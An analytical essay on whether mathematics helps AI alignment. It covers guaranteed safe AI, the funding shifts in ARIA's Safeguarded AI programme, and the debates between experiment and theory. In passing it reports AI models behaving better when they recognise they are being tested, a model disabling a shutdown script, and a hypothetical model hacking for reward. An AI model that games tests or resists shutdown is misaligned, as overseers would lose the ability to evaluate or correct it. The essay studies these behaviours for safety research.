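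DNA synthesis is a good test of how far sound models can go. Dalrymple and colleagues hope to verify that a requested sequence carries little risk of harm. According to Dickson, predicting what a new virus would do requires simulating a whole human body. Ammann answers that it is enough to check whether any of the virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell, by modelling how each one interacts with each protein on the cell's surface, because a virus that cannot enter cells cannot infect anyone. This check would also reject some useful gene therapies, and it would not cover toxic chemicals, which the original proposal includes. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds said that the DNA proposals would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

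Steve Omohundro, another co-author of the framework, defends a more modest proposal in which a biosafety board would list the permitted sequences and a proof would show only that the machine cannot make any others. This is much more plausible because human experts would decide what is dangerous.

Even then, a buyer needs to know that the physical machine matches the one described in the proof, with no hidden backdoor or manufacturing fault. Ammann suggests cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware. These could make it much harder to substitute a different machine, but someone would still have to inspect or trust the hardware.

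Dickson also accused proponents of expecting failure rates of 0%. Martinez Suñe replied that the framework allows specifications that limit the probability of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues include such limits, so Dickson's criticism is wrong about their paper. However, a proof that the probability of harm is at most 1% still depends on a sound model.

### Harms that resist specification

Some harms are difficult to define even when the model is perfect. A commenter on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* gave an example from software, where every bit is known. It may be possible to prove that a program always behaves as its author intended, but it is much harder to prove that its normal, apparently innocent requests will never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database. The specification would have to describe every way the program might damage the rest of the internet.

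Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that the limits on specifying correct behaviour are fundamental, not just practical. One result is that even simplified versions of the problem a system faces when verifying the meaning of its own output are NP-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Omohundro's answer to a similar objection applies here. Engineers do not need to verify arbitrary programs, because they can design systems that are easy to verify. This makes proofs easier to find, but a well-designed program can still have the wrong specification.

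Ammann concedes much of this. The approach suits domains that scientists understand well, such as electrical grids and supply chains. It is less suited to chaotic systems and to problems that depend on what particular individuals do. Ammann does not consider it promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended. The aim is to contain AI that is too dangerous to deal with directly while still getting useful answers from it, not to give the AI good goals.

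Critics replied that this leaves out some of the most serious risks. Ammann had listed an AI's ability to exploit human psychology among the dangers that call for containment. One commenter asked how anyone could build a sound model of human psychology, or specify that an AI must not exploit it. The commenter also asked what share of economically valuable work such AI could do if it were limited to tasks with provably correct and unique solutions. Hatfield-Dodds made the related complaint that proponents justify the need for guarantees by the dangers of general AI, but only show that guarantees are feasible in closed, well-understood domains.

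In reply to such doubts, proponents can point to many narrow guarantees that might be useful in combination. Verified software and hardware could protect power grids, water supplies and the computers that run AI, which would reduce the damage that a hostile person or a misaligned AI could do. The evidence is strongest for software. In HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, verified components such as the seL4 microkernel (the small core of an operating system) withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, even on a helicopter that carries a crew. But according to Ammann, the effort needed to prove such results has grown steeply with system size. Ammann expects AI to reduce that effort, and ARIA has made cybersecurity the first application of its programme.

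Hatfield-Dodds welcomed the prospect of more secure software but said it is "not really an AI safety agenda". Others disagreed, because a well-aligned model could still do great harm if a hostile state stole it, and AI companies cannot yet reliably prevent such a theft. Verified software would make it harder to steal a model and harder for an AI to break out of the systems that contain it, but it would not show whether the AI's advice to its users was honest.

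## Why many researchers still put engineering or philosophy first

Experimenters at AI companies have corrected dangerous behaviours in language models that people use, often with simple methods, while none of the three mathematical programmes has yet done so. This is the main reason many researchers think an alignment group gains more from a good engineer than from a good mathematician. Others think neither experiments nor theorems address the hard part of the problem, because nobody yet has the concepts to state it.

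### The case for experiments

When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and took the most ethical action to pass them. The researchers measured how the model's internal activations differed between two contrasting prompts and used the difference to suppress its awareness of being tested. The model then misbehaved about 8% of the time.

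Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) gives an example of good research in which the researchers repaired a test that had stopped working, despite having a very incomplete understanding of Sonnet 4.5. Sparse autoencoders, on which the field had spent enormous effort, did no better than a single pair of prompts.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had learned a similar lesson. It spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders, mainly by making them reproduce a network's internal values more accurately, but it could not say how accurate the reproduction needed to be. It learned more from practical trials. The team had predicted, for instance, that classifiers built on the autoencoders' features would cope better with unfamiliar inputs, and this proved mostly false. It now wants every project to include a *proxy task*, an objective test on today's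 models in which success would be real evidence of progress towards a safety goal. It tries to find out within two weeks whether a new direction is working.

Much of the mathematics does badly by this standard. Google DeepMind's team is wary of toy models and tiny language models because their quirks may not carry over to large ones. This concern applies to ARC's networks of 10 and 32 weights and to the bracket classifiers of singular learning theory. ARC does have an objective test, since its estimates must match sampling, so the complaint is more about how far its networks are from the models that matter than about missing feedback. The team is still open to theory, and says it would be delighted if singular learning theory produced a complicated method that verifiably worked.

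Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, made a more optimistic version of the case in *Alignment is not solved* in January 2026. Anthropic uses one AI agent to try to provoke a model into misbehaving and another model to judge the result. By this measure, its models improved greatly between May and November 2025. To stop the models from harming people while pursuing a task, researchers added some example data, some training prompts and some synthetic data for the reward model. From Sonnet 4.5 onwards, the rate of this behaviour was essentially zero.

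Sonnet 4.5 also recognised that it was being tested, so the zero should be treated with some caution. Leike argues that test awareness explains only a small part of the improvement. For the next model, Opus 4.5, Anthropic removed a dataset that had caused much of the awareness, and the model was both less aware of tests and less misaligned. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), the theoretical computer scientist Boaz Barak sees the same trend across several measures but thinks the improvement is too slow given the rising stakes.

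Leike concedes that all this is alignment "on easy mode", because people can still read and understand what the models produce. The plan for later is to build an AI that is as good as people at alignment research and more trustworthy, then let it work out how to align its successors. Researchers could check its work, since it would be in their own field. A commenter replied that human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, whereas many copies of one model will make the same ones. Every piece of research also involves too many small judgements for anyone to check them all.

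The case for experiments therefore depends on future systems changing gradually and showing their faults while people can still recognise them. It also depends on AI checkers not sharing the blind spots of the systems they check. Nobody can fully test these assumptions on present models, though engineers can watch for signs that the assumptions are failing.

### What organisations say they need

Employers mostly agree with the experimenters. In early 2024 MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors, interviewed 31 researchers, leaders, funders and other key figures in AI safety. From these interviews, yams, Jones and colleagues described three types of researcher. *Connectors* develop original ideas that link theory with experiment. *Iterators* run experiments quickly and learn from the results. *Amplifiers* have enough technical knowledge to do useful research but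 are best at managing people and projects.

Large AI companies, organisations with fewer than ten staff, and funders of independent researchers all put Iterators first, while organisations with 10 to 30 staff put Amplifiers first. Many interviewees asked for something like 50 more Iterators, 10 Amplifiers to manage them, and one or two Connectors. In a footnote, yams and colleagues added that they believed there were few opportunities for theoretical work unconnected to current kinds of AI.

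None of these types is simply a mathematician. The study lists Paul Christiano as a Connector but also says that most Connectors can design and run experiments. A mathematician who could not do so would have struggled to find a position in 2024.

MATS repeated the exercise in late 2025 with 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. It describes the result as a synthesis of impressions, with no statistics. Organisations still strongly preferred Iterators, but most technical ones expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over running experiments day to day. They also expected to need fewer junior people for technical work within two to five years. When a reader asked how well the 2024 findings had held up, a MATS team member replied that nobody had formally checked.

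BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports that managers most want people who can lead work independently from the start. In 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), 38 leaders of organisations most often recommended BlueDot's introductory courses, the Talos policy fellowship, and MATS to people who wanted to build their skills. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete research fellowships in 2026, so newcomers face plenty of competition.

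In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked 53 specialists about 105 areas of research on AI reliability and security. The specialists ranked practical evaluation and monitoring above theory. Forecasting of AI capabilities came first, and six of the top ten areas concerned better tests for dangerous capabilities.

The scoring partly explains this result. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied an area's importance by its tractability, for a maximum score of 25, and judged tractability by what two years and $10 million could achieve. An area that scores 5 for importance and 2 for tractability gets 10 points, while one that scores 4 on both gets 16. Slow theoretical work will therefore usually rank lower, however much it might matter in ten years. The ranking suits someone with a two-year budget but is a poor guide to whether a longer programme is worth starting.

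The hiring studies have a similar bias. A commenter on the 2024 study said that asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. Most small organisations form around one founder's idea and then hire people to carry it out, so demand for new ideas would show up as new organisations rather than vacancies.

The demand for engineers may not last either. In a 2026 experiment at Anthropic, AI agents devised a method for reducing deception that did better than experienced researchers' ideas and still worked on a model 4.5 times larger. Leike says that in an informal poll around November 2025, alignment managers at the company said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI assistants and coding tools. These results weaken the argument for hiring more people to run experiments, but they do not show that anyone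 would hire mathematicians instead.

### The case for philosophy

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen has spent about a decade on what he regards as the core of the alignment problem, and thinks most mathematicians who join the field will work on the wrong questions. In *A hermeneutic net for agency* (2023), he argues that "our concepts are inadequate for alignment". Researchers do not know what determines a mind's effects on the world, so they cannot specify those effects. When they replace a vague idea with a precise one, they often lose the part that made it promising.

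His main example is honesty. Someone might propose to make an AI safe by making it honest, so that people can ask what its plans would lead to and reject the bad ones. The intuition is that an honest AI speaks from the same point of view it plans from, so it cannot hide a plan. To make this precise, a researcher might train a second system, a reporter, to read facts from the AI's internal values. The reporter can learn to report where a piece of cheese is in a maze, because the researcher knows the answer and can correct its mistakes.

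But nobody can correct the reporter on matters that people don't understand, which is where a very capable AI is most dangerous. Even a faithful report may not make sense to the listener, just as a grandmaster can't explain to a beginner how a pawn chain was weakened without first teaching them what a pawn chain is. And if developers delete every thought that the reporter labels as being about manipulating people, they give the AI a reason to develop equivalent thoughts that the reporter doesn't recognise. The reporter is a reasonable research project, but Benson-Tilsen says it dropped the original intuition at the outset, and the researcher may not notice.

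Decision theory, one of MIRI's old subjects, has a similar difficulty. A program choosing between left and right needs to compare what happens if it outputs "left" with what happens if it outputs "right". But its output is a mathematical fact, so if it outputs "left", then "it outputs right" is a contradiction. In ordinary logic a contradiction implies everything, including both that going right earns a million pounds and that it earns nothing. A mathematician cannot fix this by proving a theorem about ordinary logic, because someone first has to decide what a sensible answer would look like, and any list of requirements is open to philosophical dispute.

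In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* (November 2025), Benson-Tilsen warns that anyone who discusses only "nice, empirical, mathematical things" will be searching under the streetlight, where problems are easy to discuss, instead of where the important ones are. On this view, the important problems are hard to explain, so they attract less funding and fewer posts. If that is right, paid work for mathematicians could grow for years without much progress on alignment.

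Benson-Tilsen compares alignment research to ancient Greeks trying to reach the Moon. In his analogy, most current alignment research is like making better sketches of the Moon with the naked eye. Some interpretability is like learning to grind stone, which may one day lead to telescopes. Most of the mathematics of ideal agents is like "mathematicians screwing around", which is healthy and eventually leads to calculus, but takes a very long time. He thinks there may be another approach that would solve alignment within 50 years, but he does not know what it is. In another comment, he grants that working on the problems where progress is easiest is largely the right policy in mathematics and science, but says it is probably too slow for alignment.

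Wei Dai reaches a related conclusion by a different argument. *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) calls a problem legible if company leaders and governments can see that it is unsolved, in which case they are unlikely to deploy an AI until someone solves it. Solving a legible problem can do harm, because it brings deployment forward while less visible problems remain. In *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, Dai adds that many of the neglected problems are philosophical. The argument counts against working on legible problems, whether or not they are mathematical. The no-coincidence conjecture, for example, is mathematically precise but not legible in Dai's sense, because no company is delaying a product until ARC proves it.

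John Wentworth also wants to clear up confusions about agency, but he distinguishes projects by whether they examine a network's internal structure. In *Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects* (2022), he advises against both running experiments on a network as a black box and proving theorems only about its behaviour. ARC's work and singular learning theory meet his criterion, but guaranteed safe AI does not, because it deliberately leaves the network unexplained.

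Some researchers who study ideal agents also dissent. *We are confused about agency* (2026), whose title is a common saying in that community, gives about 65% odds that the saying is wrong. It argues that statistics, economics, game theory and learning theory already share many powerful concepts, and that agency may be like biological life, intricate and varied but with no single missing explanation. The essay's author calls AI safety "fundamentally an engineering problem", closer to landing on the Moon than to discovering relativity. A critic answered that a biologist in 1900 might have felt equally well informed without knowing how genes regulate one another. By the end of the exchange, the author had conceded what worried the philosophers, that people lack the concepts to align an AI, and denied only that they lack the concepts to understand agents in general.

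The case for putting philosophy first requires that the danger from future systems depends on something, such as wanting or self-correction, that nobody can control without first understanding it. Experience so far is mixed. Anthropic's researchers reduced a model's awareness of tests without any theory of awareness, but that model was not trying to defeat them. The case also requires enough time to do the philosophy. Benson-Tilsen accepts this, and thinks that stopping research towards human-level AI matters more than technical alignment, and that increasing human intelligence is a better investment. Philosophers also have no equivalent of a proxy task for checking whether they are fooling themselves. Benson-Tilsen's remedy is to invent complete proposals for safe AI and then find the fundamental reason why each one fails, five or ten times as often as feels natural. This is a good way to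 discard bad ideas but is less useful for recognising a good one.

### The case for a different kind of bet

In 2023, when many people thought that language models had overtaken mathematical research, David Manheim defended it by arguing that many safety experiments investigate problems theorists had identified years earlier. One of Google DeepMind's examples fits this claim. Researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro that it would be shut down before it had finished a set of mathematics problems, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. MIRI's researchers had written about AI that resists shutdown a decade earlier. But Google DeepMind's team diagnosed the behavior without mathematics, by reading the model's chain of thought and seeing that it was confused about which instruction took priority. Once they told it that shutdown did, it always complied.

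Manheim also argued that powerful AI may arrive later than expected, and that even if simple methods work on AI of roughly human ability, they may fail on much stronger systems. In an optimistic case, regulation and ordinary alignment methods would hold for a decade or two, giving theorists time to work. He thought safety research now had enough money to fund theory without taking from engineering, and that the people best suited to mathematics were often not those best suited to machine learning. AI coding tools may have weakened this last point, since a mathematician can now run experiments with far less programming. But MATS found that senior engineers get much more from these tools than juniors, who often accept bad code uncritically.

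Christiano makes a stronger argument, which does not require experiments to be a poor bet. He puts the chance that existing methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman at 20–30%, and expects related methods to break down together:

- Researchers can adjust training so that a model learns better habits. If capable models learn to do whatever training rewards, however it is set up, every version of this will fail.
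- They can monitor a model and block harmful actions. This stops working once people cannot recognise a harmful action even when someone points it out.
- They can try to detect misalignment. But a developer who finds it may have no remedy except more of the methods above.

Suppose three methods each have a 25% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the probability that all three fail is 0.25³, or about 1.6%. If they all fail for the same reason, the probability is 25%, and adding a fourth method with the same weakness does not reduce it. Adding an unrelated method instead would reduce it to 22.5%, even if that method had only a 10% chance of working.

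Christiano expects a much smaller benefit than this from ARC's own work over the next few years. Existing methods might be sound but fail because companies apply them badly, or someone outside ARC might find a replacement. He also doubts that watching existing methods fail will show how to fix them. A model that hacks Hugging Face to earn a reward and one that tries to overthrow a government could be doing the same thing at different levels of ability.

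This argument works only if mathematical methods don't share the weakness, and they may share part of it. ARC's estimates do not require anyone to understand a model's outputs, but ARC still needs a catastrophe detector that a clever model cannot fool. Guaranteed safe AI needs a specification that covers the harm. Mathematical methods also need enough time, and Christiano expects an effort to delay dangerous AI to gain months or years, far less than Manheim's decade or two. Finally, the argument supports any approach that fails for different reasons, including philosophy, so mathematicians still have to show that theirs has a reasonable chance of working.

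Richard Ngo, commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, objected to demanding a practical justification in advance, arguing that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before inventing them. Another researcher replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements, and that many in the field expect these to reduce the risk substantially. Both can be right about the history of science, but they disagree about whether alignment is an exception to the usual pattern of small improvements.

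Even if the defence of theory succeeds, it would justify only a modest number of jobs for theorists. Christiano now thinks the large majority of alignment work should aim at scientific understanding, with a little effort going to the most promising new methods. Benson-Tilsen also thinks the field should keep doing some mathematics of ideal agents.

### Three points of disagreement

**Whether theory applies to trained models.** The experimenters have said they would change their minds if a mathematical method did better than simple ones on a current model. ARC is working towards a test of this kind, but so far it understands only tiny trained networks. Benson-Tilsen would want different evidence, because correctly estimating how often a model does X doesn't help if X is the wrong thing to measure.

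Experimenters can have a result in weeks and can usually take their skills to another employer. Theorists may need years to learn whether an idea works, and few organisations would hire them if their programme lost its funding and closed. Those who favour theory therefore need funders who will wait, but the surveys suggest that most of the field judges work by what it can deliver in a year or two.

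Leike expects AI to do most alignment research, and hiring managers expect it to take over routine experiments first. AI may take over proofs just as quickly, because a computer can check them. Nobody has a comparable way to check whether a definition captures what people care about, and Christiano warns that for some time AI's conceptual work may look better than it is. If he is right, the mathematicians the field still needs will be those who can decide what is worth proving, and their work will look much like the philosophy that Benson-Tilsen recommends.

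## What ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme hired and what it cancelled

Theorists need patient funders, and in 2024 ARIA appeared to be one. It committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, the largest public programme funding the mathematics of guaranteed safety, and opened its first competition to theorists. Within about two years it had cancelled the machine-learning part of the programme, chosen different applications and closed the theory competition to newcomers.

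### The plan of 2024

David Dalrymple, the first programme director, divided the work into three areas. Each was a reply to a common doubt, as Dalrymple's 2024 thesis explained:

- *Scaffolding* answered the doubt that anyone can specify safety in the real world. Researchers would build a language and software for writing world models and specifications and for checking proofs about them.
- *Machine learning* answered the doubt that a provably safe AI could compete with an ordinary one. Researchers would train a controller that had a proven limit on its risk and still outperformed uncertified controllers in simulation.
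- *Applications* answered the doubt that anyone would use such a system. An organisation would run one in its real operations.

The larger aim was international cooperation. Dalrymple modelled governments and companies as players in a game who can either race ahead or agree to use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. If the safe route takes decades and earns little, nobody wants the agreement. If it is somewhat faster and more profitable, everyone would gain from an agreement, but each player still does better by racing, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If the safe route is fast and profitable enough, cooperating is the best choice for any player who expects the others to cooperate.

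Dalrymple put the last threshold at roughly 15 years of research and 5% of the value of unconstrained AI. Dalrymple thought people at the time expected 30 years and 3%, and that a successful programme would change those expectations to 13 years and 6%. These numbers are guesses, and the last pair clears the threshold only narrowly, but they show why ARIA thought one impressive demonstration could matter so much. It only needed to change what powerful people believed was possible, even if it didn't make all AI safe.

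ARIA started with theory because, according to its April 2024 call for proposals, most of the programme's thesis depended on progress there. It offered up to £3.5 million for the first year and expected to make 10 to 16 awards, which works out at about £220,000 to £350,000 each. It tentatively planned another £1.9 million for a second phase, from September 2025 to September 2026.

Much of the call suited category theorists. The themes ARIA welcomed included string diagrams (drawings that represent processes as boxes joined by wires), fibrations and "categorical systems theory", as well as probabilistic logic and generalised Petri nets. Applicants had to define their problem by criteria precise enough, in principle, to enter into a proof assistant such as Lean. ARIA was willing to pay for more than 80% of a senior academic's time, or to let someone early in their career lead a project. It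 also invited people who make mathematics videos and tutorials to explain the more obscure concepts to engineers.

ARIA set few numerical targets for this work and planned instead to survey the researchers twice a year about whether they were using one another's results. It meant the survey to approximate each team's *Shapley value*, which in game theory is the amount a member adds to a group, averaged over every order in which the group could have assembled. If two theorems are worthless separately but worth £100 together, each has a Shapley value of £50. This measure suited the programme because its pieces had to fit together into a single "dissertation-length" definition of the modelling languages, written under one lead author, which software developers would then implement. ARIA hoped this definition might do for uncertain knowledge what Edgar Codd's relational model of 1970 did for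 databases.

### The theory teams

ARIA's August 2026 list of projects has 22 theory teams, more than ARIA had expected in its call. University researchers lead sixteen of them: three at Oxford, two each at University College London and Tallinn University of Technology, and one each at Edinburgh, York, Southampton, Pisa, Bristol, Birmingham, Sussex, Manchester and Kent. Independent researchers lead two more, and the other four belong to small organisations such as Topos Research UK. Category theorists make up four of the six teams outside universities.

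Sorting the projects by their titles gives a rough picture of the fields.

| Field | Teams | Still active in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Category theory | 9 | 7 |
| Formal methods, including models of concurrent and random systems | 7 | 5 |
| Logic and type theory | 2 | 2 |
| Other or unclear | 4 | 1 |

Category theorists therefore lead about 40% of the teams, making them the largest group. Some projects fit more than one field. Pawel Sobocinski's project in Tallinn, "String Diagrammatic Probabilistic Logic", could count as logic, and Mirco Giacobbe's in Birmingham applies supermartingale certificates to temporal logic, so it also draws on probability. Nearly all the teams have a background in the mathematics of programs and processes. Judging by their titles, almost none of the projects appear to involve the geometry or statistics that singular learning theory needs, so ARIA's grants created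 few opportunities for mathematicians from those fields.

Seven projects had closed by August 2026, but this does not show that they failed. The first grants were always due to end in September 2025, and teams had to reapply for the second phase. ARIA had also said that it would move from exploration to a single coherent solution. The closures fit that plan, because the fields nearest the centre of the programme lost the fewest projects. Vanessa Kosoy's "Learning-Theoretic AI Safety", which started from a theory of learning instead of a modelling language, was one of the projects that closed.

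The list doesn't include grant sizes. If the two planned budgets, which total £5.4 million, funded all 22 teams, the average would be about £245,000 per team across both phases. That total is about 9% of the £59 million.

ARIA planned to give much more money to software builders than to theorists. Innovate UK Business Connect's funding notice, *ARIA: Safeguarded AI*, lists £14.2 million for three to six teams to develop the software platform and its user interface over 27 to 30 months. Dalrymple wanted software organisations that were strong in mathematics to build the platform, so some of this money may employ mathematicians, but as members of engineering teams.

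A further £3.4 million was for work on law, politics and public consent, according to Innovate UK Business Connect. ARIA lists six of these projects, including one on AI that follows the law. Markus Brill's team at Warwick uses social choice theory, a branch of mathematical economics, to study how to combine different people's safety preferences. This part of the programme comes closest to addressing who decides what a specification should contain.

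### Stopping the machine-learning phase

The biggest grant in the plan was for machine learning. In April 2025 ARIA (2025) invited up to five teams, each with one or two full-time-equivalent staff, to spend three and a half months writing detailed proposals. It then opened a competition for one £18 million grant, with a deadline of 1 October. The grant would go to a non-profit with unusually strong security and governance, because ARIA thought the results might be dangerous if handled carelessly.

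That organisation was to adapt existing frontier AI models to four tasks: helping scientists turn their knowledge into formal models, reasoning consistently about those formal models, finding guarantees that a plan was safe, and training controllers with a more cautious backup.

As the deadline approached, Dalrymple told ARIA's chief technology officer and Nora Ammann, then the programme's technical specialist, that ARIA would probably fund nobody. "What if we just stop it right now?" the technology officer replied. Dalrymple had not realised they could do this so late in the process, but quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive. Dalrymple told the story in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview that ARIA published on 28 November 2025.

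Dalrymple's reason was how quickly general AI was improving. Over the previous year, every new frontier model had been more capable than Dalrymple expected, and measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI capabilities, showed the same trend. Many of the abilities ARIA had planned to buy now seemed likely to arrive soon without its help. A specialist team might have spent two years reaching a level of ability that commercial models had already passed.

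This was a reasonable bet, though the evidence for it was uneven. The METR measurements that Dalrymple cited covered software research and development, so they are little evidence of whether a model can describe a power grid soundly or train a controller with a proven backup. The evidence is stronger for proofs about code. ARIA later cited a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 specifications. General-purpose models, none of them trained for Safeguarded AI, together produced verified programs for 82% of the benchmark's tasks in the verification language Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean.

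ARIA lets its programme directors change course quickly, which is a risk for researchers who depend on its funding. Cancelling the competition probably kept £18 million from going to a project that would have become outdated, but several teams had just spent months preparing to compete.

ARIA moved the £18 million to the tooling area, formerly called scaffolding. The tools were originally meant for certifying AI that controls physical systems, but would now also cover software, hardware, groups of AI agents and less formal kinds of knowledge. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between power stations, water systems or air traffic controllers. Many of these connections used to have dedicated wires but now run over the internet.

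Dalrymple also hoped that AI companies would train their models on the toolkit's problems. A model can sometimes pass a set of tests by exploiting a gap in them, but a proof checker accepts only a program that is correct in every case the specification covers. ARIA, which in the 2024 plan was building a constraint on frontier AI, would then also be helping to make frontier AI better at formal reasoning.

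It is unclear how much of the £18 million is for mathematicians. Ammann's May 2026 thesis gives no separate figure for theory, and much of the tooling it describes is software infrastructure. One part is a database in which many AI agents could work on proofs at once. It would store a theorem only after checking its proof, and would record dead ends as well as successes. Building it requires expertise in databases, compilers and version control as much as in category theory.

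### From gatekeepers to cybersecurity

In April 2025 the programme had nine teams working on uses for the technology, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of how the chains operate. ARIA had planned a second competition for physical systems of this kind. It cancelled the competition in 2026 but let the existing projects finish and considered extending a few.

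The applications were supposed to show that companies could offer powerful AI through a guarded interface, with much less risk than a general chatbot. That helps only if dangerous AI is hard to obtain any other way, because a gatekeeper does nothing to stop an attacker who runs a similar model without one. ARIA's explanation was that rapid progress had falsified this assumption.

Ammann took over as programme director and Dalrymple became a technical advisor. ARIA did not change the contracts of the tooling teams, including the theorists. The May 2026 thesis has two areas instead of three. Tooling is still the first, and applications has moved from third to second. Ammann also wrote that a timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely, and that the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient.

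The 2024 plan already included resilience, but as one benefit of a global agreement to keep the most powerful AI behind gatekeepers. Without that agreement, the programme loses the largest payoff in Dalrymple's game. Ammann still holds a more modest version of the same idea, and hopes that working examples will change what engineers and standards bodies think is achievable.

Cybersecurity suits the mathematics better than most of the earlier applications. Critics of guaranteed safe AI doubted that anyone could write a sound model of the physical world, but the behaviour of software can, at least in principle, be fully described. In its May 2026 cybersecurity call, ARIA argues that attackers now have the advantage because they need only one flaw, while defenders must find them all. Proving that a program always behaves as specified removes whole classes of flaw at once. It does not stop phishing,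 bad configuration, tampering by suppliers or leaks through a chip's physical behaviour. ARIA estimates that 30–40% of the damage from cyberattacks comes from those that use neither human nor supply-chain routes.

The old obstacle to verifying software was the labour it took. Verifying the seL4 microkernel's 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years, a rate of fewer than 350 lines per person per year. ARIA wants to find out how far AI can reduce that labour. In its £20 million call, it sought teams of typically two to four people to work in eight-week cycles. In each cycle, a team spends six weeks building and verifying a component, an independent team attacks it for a week, and the first team spends the last week studying the results and choosing a harder target.

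Each team can receive £2.5–3.5 million, so one cybersecurity grant is about as large as the entire first-year budget for theory. ARIA expected teams to budget up to £200,000 per cycle for computing, on average. A team that started in September 2026 could complete about eight cycles before the work ends in November 2027 and spend up to £1.6 million on computing, or roughly half its grant.

By October 2026 ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects, with aims ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The containment work is somewhat related to the programme's original purpose, but a proof that an agent cannot break out of its software container is much narrower than a proof that its plan for a power grid is safe.

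ARIA advertised budgets totalling £43 million for theory, the platform, social questions and cybersecurity. The £18 million for machine learning brings the total to £61 million, which exceeds the programme's £59 million even without counting the nine original application teams. Either some of these sums overlap or ARIA spent less than it advertised, so they are a better guide to its priorities than to its actual spending.

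### Results so far and the end of the money

The clearest published result from the theory teams is the April 2026 paper by Capucci and Myers on combining stability proofs, which Ammann includes on the programme's reading list. It makes progress on the problem ARIA set but does not provide practical software.

The dissertation-length definition was still a plan in the summer of 2026. Ammann's May thesis describes it as something the programme aims to deliver, and ARIA called it the "intended output" in its August list. The definition was supposed to guide the people building the platform, who now have their own deadline. If they design their own language because the theory is late, ARIA will have paid for good papers and a useful toolkit with little connection between them. It would be a better sign if the platform used a rule that one of the theory teams had proved correct to combine two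 quite different models, such as one of a controller's code and one of the heat in a building.

Timing is the more immediate problem for mathematicians looking for work. Tooling was fully funded by May 2026, the theory call is closed, and the programme ends in late 2027. Dalrymple's thesis had described ARIA's role as fundamental research that might produce results in three to ten years. But the second phase of theory funding was due to finish in September 2026, little more than two years after the first awards, which is a short time to develop a new branch of mathematics.

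The only competition still open in December 2026 is for cybersecurity. On its funding page, ARIA asks for expertise in security and systems engineering, formal methods and proof engineering, and working with AI. Proof engineers write machine-checked proofs about programs, which takes mathematical skill that some of the theory teams could supply. But ARIA used to hire people to invent a language for proofs, and it now hires people who can use AI to produce proofs in existing languages. A category theorist without experience of software verification would have had a good chance of being hired in 2024 but would now need partners with the required expertise.

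ARIA has announced no direct successor. Ammann was considering another call for applications in 2027, but not for theory. In 2026 ARIA moved Safeguarded AI from a funding area called "Mathematics for Safe AI" to one called "Trust Everything, Everywhere", where ARIA's *Opportunity seeds* page lists just one other programme, Scaling Trust. That programme, which opened its first call in February 2026, is the closest to a continuation. It has a track for turning security that has only been tested into provable guarantees. *ARIA Scaling Trust*, a notice for applicants, lists funding of £2–3 million for each research centre and £100,000–300,000 for each exploratory project, and includes cryptography, AI security, game theory and robotics among the skills wanted. A cryptographer could move to Scaling Trust easily, but most of the category theorists would have to change subject or find another funder.

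## Jobs, pay and funding for mathematicians since 2022

A theorist whose ARIA grant is ending can apply to more places than in 2022. The largest is Resolution, a nonprofit founded in 2026 with a grant of up to $160 million for alignment theory and related experiments. But most of the new money comes from one funder, and even the organisations best known for mathematics hire many people to write software and run experiments.

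### What Timaeus and ARC advertised

Timaeus exists to apply singular learning theory (SLT) to alignment, so its job adverts are a good test of whether a mathematical agenda creates jobs for mathematicians. In July 2024 it advertised for two research assistants on six-month contracts, paying from $35 an hour without benefits, equivalent to about $73,000 a year. Applicants had to be strong in Python and ML engineering. Knowledge of SLT was optional, and the requirements did not mention mathematics.

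By April 2026 Timaeus had about 20 people and was offering up to $200,000 a year. It had also advertised twice in between.

| Advert | Posts | Pay | Mathematics required |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 2 research assistants | From $35 an hour | None stated |
| Early 2025 | 1 research lead, 2 scientists, 1 engineer | $70,000–140,000 a year | Strong background for scientists |
| January 2026 | Scientists and engineers | $50–100 an hour | Strong background for scientists |
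| April 2026 | 3 scientists, 1 engineer, possibly 1 research lead | $80,000–200,000 a year | Strong background for scientists, plus a graduate degree in a mathematical subject for theorists |

If demand includes every post with mathematical training as a stated requirement, Timaeus's scientists count from 2025 onwards. Two of the four posts in early 2025 then qualify, as do three of the four definite posts in April 2026. But running experiments was the first duty Timaeus listed for its scientists in both early 2025 and January 2026. A stricter count, limited to people whose main job is to prove theorems, includes nobody before April 2026.

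The April advert describes three kinds of scientist. The theorist needs a graduate degree, preferably a doctorate, in mathematics, mathematical physics or theoretical computer science, and programming experience is only a plus. The experimentalist scales up existing methods to models with more than 10 billion weights. The computational statistician improves the sampling methods that Timaeus uses to measure networks. Timaeus expected that many of its best candidates would not fit neatly into one profile, so the advert does not specify how many theorists Timaeus would hire. If it hired one, that person would fill a quarter of the definite posts.

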